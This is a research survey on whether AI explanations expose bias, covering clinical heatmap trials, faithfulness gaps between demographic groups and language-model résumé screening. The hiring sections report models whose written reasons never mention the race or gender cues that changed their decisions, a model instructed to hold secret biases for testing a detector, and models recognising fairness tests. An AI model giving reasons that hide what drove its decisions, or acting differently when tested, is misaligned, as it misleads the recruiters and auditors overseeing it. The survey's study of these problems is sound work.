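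The warning did not help people who had maps. Their median rating of the faulty network was 3 with or without it. A warning is evidently not enough if the map also highlights things the network ignores.

### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply published later the same year, reached a more favorable conclusion by replacing the human reader with a computer. It tested explanations in four steps.

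1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted signal and 100 that do not.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and label each explanation "faulty" or "sound" according to its network.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone.
4. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gets 0.5. The images showed simple shapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. With maps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one collection of shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. It scored 0.68 to 0.89 with influential training images and 0.57 to 0.74 with a concept-based method.

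In the second collection, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on maps of images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that a person could use to identify the faulty networks. The fault had apparently changed how the networks processed unrelated images, and the classifier could detect that change in the maps.

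This approach is related to the consistency score from the retinopathy study. In theory, the lowest average loss that such a classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − JSD(explanations from faulty networks, explanations from sound networks)

where JSD is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Djoumessi and Berens applied the divergence to two average maps, whereas here it compares two whole collections of maps, so averaging cannot blur the differences away. In practice, Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the equation to hold.

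The two papers disagree partly because they score explanations differently. To test the original measures, Cardozo and colleagues made a set of ideal maps and a set of pure noise. On the measure for known signals, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so a useless method looked nearly perfect. Their own classifier scored 0.82 on the ideal maps and 0.51 on the noise.

The more important difference is what "unknown" means. In the first paper, it means that the person looking at the maps has never thought of the signal. In the reply, it means that the image need not contain the signal, but the classifier has already been trained on 140 labelled networks, half of which have the fault it will be tested on. An auditor has one network and no labels. To use the same method, she would have to guess the bias, plant it in dozens of networks and train a classifier on their maps, so the bias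 would no longer be unknown. Both papers can be right, because maps may contain evidence of a bias that people looking at them cannot see, at least in networks that sort simple shapes.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians might be better than a general audience at spotting a bias because they know what disease looks like, and US regulators have hoped so. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that Food and Drug Administration guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The article also describes a 2023 randomized trial in JAMA by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues that tested whether such a review protects clinicians from a biased model.

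The trial involved 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with it, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and the other three used a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

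The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three planted biases. One model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always rated COPD as highly likely when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of the three biased models.

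Without AI, the clinicians' judgments were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have no effect or could recover more than half of the lost points. If heatmaps had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model than with the standard one, where they added 1.5 points.

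The heatmaps showed clear signs of the bias. To produce the bias against older patients, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. In one example, the heatmap highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine but not the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what the heatmap means. Here, the clinician has to notice the bones, realize that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model has confused age with disease. It is easier to dismiss the highlighting as imprecise, which is often reasonable with coarse maps.

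This was also an easy case, because the network visibly relied on the wrong part of the body. A clinician has even less to notice if a network relies on the right areas in everyone but detects less disease in one group.

### Lay people, family doctors and a balanced model

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied a model that was about equally accurate for light and dark skin. They trained a network to tell melanoma from harmless moles, using a method that reduced the difference in balanced accuracy between skin tones from 9.1 points to 2.1. Each of 623 people without medical training then judged 12 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark skin. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right about ten and wrong about two.

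Everyone saw the network's prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change for each group in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
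| Nothing more | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation made people follow the network more, whether the network was right or wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but when the network was wrong, written explanations did significantly more harm than the prediction alone.

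The written explanations were plausible but could not be faithful, because they had no connection to the network's reasoning. The researchers gave the photograph and the network's diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, and told it to explain the diagnosis. When the network mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Lay people relied on these explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), an article on the Nature Medicine version of the study, that vague or generic explanations were more convincing.

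Suppose a model is right for 90% of photographs of light skin and 70% of photographs of dark skin, and that people react to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment. If they saw only the model's prediction, their accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 8.6 − 0.1 × 14.6 = 6.3 points for light skin, but only 1.6 points for dark skin. With written explanations, it would rise by about 10 and 3 points. The model would therefore widen the gap between skin tones by about 5 points without explanations and about 7 points with them. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would count the explanations as a success, because overall accuracy would be higher with them.

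The gap seems to have narrowed with the balanced model. Lay people were 3.3 points less accurate on dark skin without AI and 1.7 points less accurate with it, but the intervals overlap considerably (0.9 to 5.7, and −0.7 to 4.1). These results also pool all four displays, so they cannot show whether any explanation contributed. The simplest interpretation is that advice of equal quality for both skin tones made people's accuracy more equal.

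In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs without a list of options. Their accuracy was 11.5% on their own and 21.5 percentage points higher with AI. The prediction alone helped most and the written explanation least, although the difference was not significant. The accuracy gap between skin tones fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points, again with considerable uncertainty.

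Wrong advice hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. That may be partly true, since medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more. But with an accuracy of only 11.5%, the physicians could not have dropped by 21 points, as lay people with written explanations did. And if a physician would have misdiagnosed a photograph anyway, copying wrong advice does not lower their accuracy.

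The researchers also chose cases so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, although its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was 47.8%. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed physicians' gap between skin tones, while one with 47% accuracy widened it. The accuracy measures are not identical, but the comparison suggests that the AI might not have narrowed the gap if the physicians had seen a typical mix of cases.

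### Trust, accuracy and unequal errors

Studies of explanations often measure trust, the easiest of their effects to produce. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it came with explanations. But confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. The physicians in the skin disease experiment became significantly more confident only with Grad-CAM maps and written explanations, yet the written explanations improved their accuracy least. Physicians with written explanations did get better at knowing when they were right, but lay people became worse at this when the AI was wrong.

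The evidence on whether AI explanations improve clinicians' accuracy is mixed. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and SmoothGrad maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not significant. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) report a gain in accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The systematic review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

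A gain in accuracy doesn't show that people can catch errors, because anything that makes them agree with a mostly correct AI will raise their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is an extreme case because the AI's advice was always correct. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) comes closer to a real test because it included 6 incorrect recommendations on chest X-rays alongside 18 correct ones. But each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, so it is hard to separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the image.

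Even a clinician who catches individual errors may not notice that they are more common in one group. A standard statistical test needs about 80 ill patients from each group, all with confirmed diagnoses, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities of 80% and 60%. If 10% of people are ill, that means following up about 800 people per group. The lay people judging moles saw six photographs of each skin tone, and the AI was wrong about two of the twelve. Explanations of single cases can make up for having so few cases only if they look different in the group with more errors.

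None of these experiments compared how well people spot bias from explanations and from a table of errors by group. A direct test would give participants two models with the same overall accuracy, only one of which makes more errors for one group. Some participants would see explanations and others the table, and all would say which model was unequal and which group it harmed.

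## Are explanations equally faithful for every group?

Comparing explanations across groups is informative only if they are about equally faithful in each. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant facts such as the hospital's name and the patient's zip code. The explanations for men correctly list these facts, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgment. The explanations for women wrongly list fever and heart rate, so doctors follow the model's bad advice. Unfaithful explanations can also hide a difference in how the model treats each group. If the model used zip codes only for women, but the explanations listed fever and heart rate for everyone, an auditor comparing the explanations would find no difference.

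### Two measures of the gap

For tabular data, many methods explain a model by imitating it with a simpler one. LIME, for example, makes thousands of altered copies of one person's data, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the results, prioritizing the copies closest to the original. The formula's weights are the explanation. An auditor can measure the explanation's faithfulness as the share of people for whom the formula and the model reach the same decision.

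Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define the faithfulness gap in two ways. If F is the faithfulness for everyone and Fⱼ is the faithfulness for group j, then

largest shortfall = the largest value of F − Fⱼ over all groups

mean difference = the average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups

Suppose an imitation agrees with the model for 96% of the 800 people in Group 1, 90% of the 150 in Group 2 and 78% of the 50 in Group 3. Overall faithfulness is 94.2%, so the largest shortfall, in Group 3, is 94.2 − 78 = 16.2 points. The pairs of groups differ by 6, 12 and 18 points, so the mean difference is 12 points.

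The shortfall can look small when the worst-served group is also the largest, because that group dominates the average. If faithfulness were 90% for 800 people and 100% for the other 200, the average would be 92% and the shortfall only 2 points, although the groups differ by 10.

### An audit of four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of four datasets. They explained each model in four ways. LIME and SHAP explain the model's output for one person at a time. The other two methods imitate the whole model, one with a small decision tree and the other with a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The table shows the gaps for the neural networks, in percentage points. AUROC here measures how well the imitation ranks the people the network flags above those it does not.

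| Outcome (groups) | Method | Largest shortfall | Mean difference | Mean difference in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | LIME | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| High income (sex) | Tree | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | LIME | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | Tree | 11.5 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | LIME | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | Tree | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
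| Reoffending (race) | LIME | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Reoffending (race) | Tree | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The paper's headline gap between groups is up to 7%, but some gaps in its tables are much larger. Gaps were mostly smaller for logistic regression, which a linear formula can imitate well. One exception was the tree for deaths in intensive care, with a gap of 8.1 points in AUROC but only 1.2 in agreement.

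The worst-served group is sometimes the largest one. With LIME, the income network's shortfall is a third of the difference between the sexes, so the worse-served sex must make up two thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men. Across 16 combinations of dataset, model and whole-model imitation, the worst-served group was the largest in seven.

SHAP had no gap in faithfulness between groups when it used every feature, because its contributions always add up to the model's output. But we can learn little about a model's errors from equal faithfulness. For the bar exam, the logistic regression's accuracy differed between racial groups by an average of 16.4 points, and SHAP reproduced its outputs perfectly for all of them. Gaps in faithfulness appeared when SHAP used only some of the features, as it often does in practice to keep explanations short.

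A faithfulness gap can distort a fairness audit in a predictable way. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap in the imitation's outputs = gap in the model's outputs + gap in average error

where the error is the imitation's output minus the model's. Suppose a model flags 50% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2, but its imitation flags 45% and 35%. The average errors are −5 and +5 points, so an auditor who examines only the imitation sees a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

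Errors in opposite directions cancel in this equation. For LIME and the income network, the gap in average error was 0.8 points, although agreement differed by 20.6 points. LIME's formulas therefore gave nearly the right difference between the average scores of men and women, while misrepresenting many more individual decisions about men than about women. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the auditor wants to compare averages or explain individual decisions.

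The practical harm is uncertain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated law school admissions, assuming that an officer given a correct prediction decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. When the prediction is wrong, they assumed the officer decides correctly 65% of the time with a good explanation and 68% with a poor one. If the model is right 90% of the time, a 15-point faithfulness gap would change the officer's accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point, though that would still affect about 200 of 60,000 applicants. But the figures for good explanations come from an experiment on a different task, and those for poor explanations are guesses.

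### Which models and methods have gaps, and why

Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on data about credit, school performance and reoffending. They measured faithfulness and several other properties, such as how many features an explanation contains. Of 162 combinations, 30 showed a significant difference between groups, compared with about eight expected by chance. However, each test compared results from five random splits of the same dataset. The splits overlap, which makes the evidence weaker than the p-values suggest.

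The main test of faithfulness adds a little noise to every feature except the five the explanation ranks highest. A large change in the prediction means the explanation missed something important. Seven of the 11 significant gaps on this test involved neural networks.

SHAP had no gap in the other audit, but here it had significant faithfulness gaps in four out of nine tests (including a second test for linear models), more than any other method. The two results do not conflict, because SHAP's contributions can add up to the right output even if the five largest miss features that affect it. The noise test can also show a gap when the explanations are equally good. If one group has more borderline scores, where predictions change most easily, noise will change its predictions more.

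Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, showed the most differences between groups overall, in nine of 27 tests. But five of the nine were differences in the number of features in the explanation, which may be faithful if the model uses more features for one group.

To find the causes, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated data on 20,000 people and explained the resulting models with LIME. The biggest cause was a feature whose relationship to the outcome differed between groups. In the extreme case, higher values made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other. The mean difference in faithfulness reached 27.6 points for a neural network that was not given each person's group, and 5.9 points for one that was.

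A likely reason is that the other features in the simulation nearly reveal a person's group. The first network could therefore learn a separate rule for each group, but its function would have to bend sharply between them, and a linear formula cannot reproduce that bend. But in real income data, withholding people's sex slightly reduced the gap, from 7.8 to 6.7 points.

Other causes mattered less. Removing part of one group's range of values from the training data produced a gap of up to 4.5 points, and leaving out a relevant feature produced a gap of up to 1.6. Reducing a group's share of the training data from 50% to 5% made almost no difference when the model did not use group membership. This may be why Balagopalan and colleagues got little benefit from giving every group equal weight when they fitted the decision tree. A version of LIME that gives extra weight to the points it first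 gets wrong worked better, reducing the gaps for neural networks in three of the four datasets.

An explanation method can serve one group worse even if it doesn't respond to people's group. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that when language models describe a prediction in words, they make mistakes about certain feature values, no matter who has them. Those values are more common in some groups, so those groups' explanations contain more mistakes.

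### Deleting and inserting pixels

An attribution map makes no prediction that an auditor could compare with the network's, so image researchers test whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. *RISE* (2018) introduced the two standard tests, deletion and insertion. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, in *Supplementary material for RISE*, give the procedure for deletion:

1. Run the original image through the network and record the probability of the class.
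2. Turn the pixels that the map ranks highest black, a fixed number at a time.
3. Run the altered image through the network and record the new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole image is black.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels deleted, and calculate the area under the curve.

If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly and the area is small. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the pixels is removed. The area is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325, where each number in the sum is the average of two neighboring probabilities. Insertion instead starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

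*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) also deletes and restores pixels in random order, because an area means little without a comparison. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order, and its insertion area was 0.888, compared with 0.605.

### When the tests disagree about skin tone

*Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* (2026) applies both tests to photographs of skin conditions on a range of skin tones. It examines two large pretrained networks: DINOv3, a general-purpose model, and PanDerm, a dermatology model introduced in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024). It uses Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ to produce the maps.

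DINOv3 had a significant faithfulness gap, but which group was disadvantaged depended on the test. PanDerm had no significant gap, and its accuracy also differed less between skin tones. The paper concludes that accuracy alone may hide unequal explanations. That is possible, but here the network with the smaller accuracy gap was also the one without a significant faithfulness gap. Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, and a gap can be nonsignificant because there are few images of one skin tone.

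A difference in confidence could cause a reversal like DINOv3's even if the maps were equally good. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for Group A and 0.6 for Group B, and that every other point on Group B's curves is also two thirds as high as on Group A's. If Group A's areas are 0.30 for deletion and 0.66 for insertion, Group B's are 0.20 and 0.44. Group B's maps then appear more faithful on deletion and less faithful on insertion. Dividing each area by the group's starting probability gives both groups 0.33 for deletion and 0.73 for insertion.

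The shape of the maps may also affect their scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. If a network's maps are more spread out for one skin tone, the two tests could favor different groups. But the pattern is not universal, since *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) recommends the coarser of its two versions when deletion is the main measure.

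An auditor who reports only one of the tests could therefore name either group as worse served. The auditor has to state which test they used and why, and should choose it to fit the claim they are making. Deletion tests whether the prediction depends on the highlighted pixels, while insertion tests whether those pixels are enough to produce it. For example, the claim that a network can recognize melanoma from the lesion alone requires an insertion test. The auditor should choose the test before seeing the results, correct for differences in confidence, and include a random pixel order for each group. If the tests still disagree, the auditor can report the gap on each test but cannot conclude that one group gets better explanations overall.

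### Is deleting pixels a fair test on dark skin?

Turning a pixel black changes a photograph of light skin more than one of dark skin. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a light-skin pixel might fall from 0.8 to 0, and a dark-skin pixel from 0.3 to 0. On light skin, the deleted area also has a hard edge and could look like a dark lesion. The edge might disrupt the network's prediction and make the probability fall faster, so that the map seems more faithful. Or the network might classify the black patch as melanoma, which would keep that probability high and make the map seem less faithful. Insertion has a similar problem because its black starting image is closer to a photograph of dark skin.

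Other replacements are not neutral either. A gray patch may be closer to some skin tones than to others, and blurring removes less detail where a lesion contrasts less with the skin around it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that in breast MRI, Grad-CAM and a method called Gradient Attention Rollout were always the best two on deletion, but which came first depended on the replacement. The study ultimately used attention masking, which makes the network ignore the deleted parts of the image, so no replacement color is needed. This works only for networks that use attention to combine information from separate patches of an image.

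Researchers do not appear to have measured how much skin tone affects the deletion test itself. They could do so using software from *CAMEO* (2026), a method for training fairer skin classifiers. The software replaces the skin around a lesion with synthetic skin of any of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, from lightest to darkest, and leaves every pixel inside the lesion's outline unchanged. An auditor could make a light and a dark version of each photograph and delete the same pixels from both in the same random order. Because this order would not come from an explanation map, any difference between the curves that remained after correcting for confidence would be caused by the test or the network's response to the skin, not the quality of an explanation. Repeating the test with the deleted pixels replaced by black, gray or a blur would show which replacement makes the results depend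 least on skin tone. The results might not carry over fully to real patients, because the skin is artificial and real lesions can look different on dark skin.

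## Do language models' written reasons show group bias?

A language model that screens job applicants can give its reasons in words, so a recruiter doesn't have to interpret a heatmap. Researchers test such models with pairs of résumés that are identical except for cues to the applicant's race or gender, usually a name and pronouns. If one version consistently gets more interviews, the cues must be the cause. The medical studies couldn't isolate the cause this way because their patient groups also differed in how ill they were. But nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, so the résumé tests measure gaps in how often a model selects each group, not in how often it is right.

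### One résumé, two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (June 2025), Karvonen and Marks tested eight models on the résumés of IT workers. Four were proprietary (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The other four, from Google and Mistral, were open-weight, so anyone can inspect their internals. Newer models have since superseded all eight.

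Every prompt Karvonen and Marks used included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With a simple prompt, interview rates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location, text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points, averaged over the four wordings, and always favored Black over White candidates and female over male ones. Removing the diversity language from Meta's careers page text left gaps of a similar size.

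In the tests where the models explained their decisions and still showed a significant gap, the researchers searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o read them. They found no mention of race or gender. In its reasoning mode, Claude 4 Sonnet favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

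In one of these pairs, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker". Both explanations listed about 20 years of IT experience, an engineering degree and leadership as strengths, and a government background, a poorly presented résumé and possibly dated technical skills as concerns. The model concluded that Williams's skills would transfer to a private company, but that the same background might not put Baker among the top applicants. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one, and recruiters may not question the decision anyway. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI and followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

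### How written reasons differ from maps

As in the retinopathy study, the explanations cite much the same evidence across groups, but the decisions differ. The explanations may match for a different reason, however. A Grad-CAM map is computed from the network's internals, and it can match another group's map because it leaves out how strong the evidence was. Written reasons have no such fixed link to the computation, so they can omit the deciding factor altogether. This happened in the hiring tests, where changing the name and pronouns changed the decision but no explanation mentioned them.

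The prompts may be part of why the explanations didn't mention race or gender, since citing either would have contradicted the instructions. But written reasons can also mislead without such instructions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that when researchers asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, the models sometimes gave reasons for answering "yes" both times.

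In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unmentioned influences and tested seven models on the same résumés. One language model proposes attributes that might matter and writes two versions of each résumé, and another checks whether the screening model's reasoning cites the attribute. An attribute still counted as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in up to 30% of the pairs with different decisions. Five of the seven models favored women, and five favored Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points, usually without citing either attribute. To test the method, the team instructed a model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

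Mentioning an attribute does not prove that it affected the decision, either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. When judging loan applications, Grok often noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. An audit that counts mentions would therefore flag more responses from the model that discusses these attributes more openly, whether or not its decisions were more biased.

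Comparing the tone of the reasons can also mislead an auditor, because the tone may reflect the résumé's wording and give little sign of the effect of the candidate's name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five older models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with female and male versions. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The models' written recommendations used more words about warmth and fewer about agency, such as taking charge, for female candidates. But the researchers had put words like "empathetic" in the female versions and "decisive" in the male ones, and the recommendations largely repeated that difference. When the researchers gave both sexes the same descriptions in 300 résumés and changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models, acting as ordinary recruiters, still estimated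 higher salaries for men, but the tone of the recommendations rarely changed significantly.

A broader study, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was mostly below 0.6. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36% of the variation in the answer's bias.

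### Models released in 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, four of them released in 2026, on 24,024 pairs of profiles each for race and 48,048 for gender. The table gives gaps in percentage points, and a positive gap means the model selected more White or male candidates.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
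| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

These gaps are much smaller than 12 points, but the prompts contained no careers page and no demand for selectivity. The older models also had small gaps under simple prompts, so the newer ones might have larger gaps under realistic conditions. The models answered with a single word, so the test cannot show whether their written reasons would mention race or gender.

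The gap can also be near zero even when many decisions change. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 of the race pairs, or 7.4%, but 871 of these favored the White candidate and 904 the Black one. Some borderline decisions might change with any new name. Comparing the model's answers across pairs of White names would show how many of the changes are unrelated to race.

Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found no model with a Black–White hiring gap that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But when the researchers asked Gemini to classify the task, it identified 96% to 100% of the cases as fairness tests, even when the researchers had disguised its purpose.

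### Does asking for reasons change the bias?

In Karvonen and Marks's tests, asking the proprietary models to reason before answering removed the 6- to 9-point race gaps that Meta's company description had produced. The gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested the same idea with résumés in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a particular ethnicity and gender. Asking the 18 models for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict slightly increased the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models compared two résumés and from 6.3 to 7.2 points when they scored each one separately. Some models improved and others got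 worse, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant.

Longer reasoning had a clearer effect on individual decisions. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to predict income, reoffending or credit default from pairs of descriptions that differed only in the person's sex or race. They tested each model with reasoning on and off. Across 41,404 pairs, turning reasoning on removed a difference between the two answers in 620 cases and created one in 3,508, raising the share of pairs with different answers from 1.7% to 8.6%.

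The gap between groups, however, grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and barely changed in one. This is possible because decisions that change in opposite directions cancel out. Pan and colleagues always took the model's most likely next word, so random sampling cannot explain the changes. But any small edit can alter the course of a long chain of reasoning, so some of the changes may reflect general instability more than a bias against one group. Written reasons can sometimes reveal a bias, as in one published example that contains gendered reasoning about income.

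On questions about gender stereotypes, the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the test. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues used questions whose correct answer is always that the text does not provide enough information (*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, 2026). On one set, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's share of correct answers from 64% to 95%. On another, the share for the reasoning model QwQ stayed at 64%, but its preference for stereotyped over anti-stereotyped answers doubled from 0.35 to 0.70, where 1 is the maximum.

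### Removing the cues

If written reasons are unreliable, a company might try removing the applicant's race and gender from the input. This works when the name is the main cue. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, five models favored women even when told to ignore names and gender. Deleting the name removed nearly all the effect in the four models the researchers could analyze.

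But other details can reveal ethnicity and gender. In the Singapore study, Gemini 3 Flash was given résumés without names and still identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages listed, and gender from activities and hobbies. Chinese men ranked highest on average, while Malay and Indian women were usually near the bottom. Deleting every revealing detail would also remove information that an employer might legitimately want.

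Karvonen and Marks instead changed how the model processed the résumé. At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. For example, the activations' position along one direction indicates whether the text suggests a Black or a White person. The method has five steps.

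1. Run texts about people from both groups through the model, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result, which gives a direction u of length 1.
3. Find the positions of the two averages along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. As the model reads a résumé, move each activation v along u until its position is b.
5. Measure the model's decisions again.

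With one direction, step 4 is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u is the activation's position along u. If the two groups average 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 1.3 moves up by 0.7, so both end at 2, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers applied this to race and gender together, at every layer and every word.

In the four open-weight models, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, not from the résumés. They also worked when the only cue was membership in a college's alumni network, such as Morehouse College, where most students are Black, or Emory University, where most are not.

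### What the internal evidence shows

The edit provides stronger evidence than a map or a written reason because it shows how changing part of the computation affects the decisions. If moving activations along the race direction closes the gap, the gap depended on information along that direction.

It does not show that the direction contains only race. After the edit, the smallest model, Gemma-3 12B, accepted 67.0% of applicants in the realistic tests, up from 53.5%. This increase is hard to attribute mainly to the removal of bias, which is how Karvonen and Marks explain such changes. If race and gender gaps of 12 points each added up, the average acceptance rate would be 12 points below the rate for the most favored group. Raising everyone to that group's rate would then add 12 points, less than the observed 13.5. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell by 3.7 points, although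 the other three models lost about 1 point or less.

Karvonen and Marks also searched for missing reasons in different models from the ones they edited. They could edit only open-weight models, and they examined the explanations of proprietary ones. Arcuschin and colleagues partly close this gap, because they found unmentioned race bias in Gemma-3 12B and unmentioned gender bias in Gemma-3 27B, both of which Karvonen and Marks had edited.

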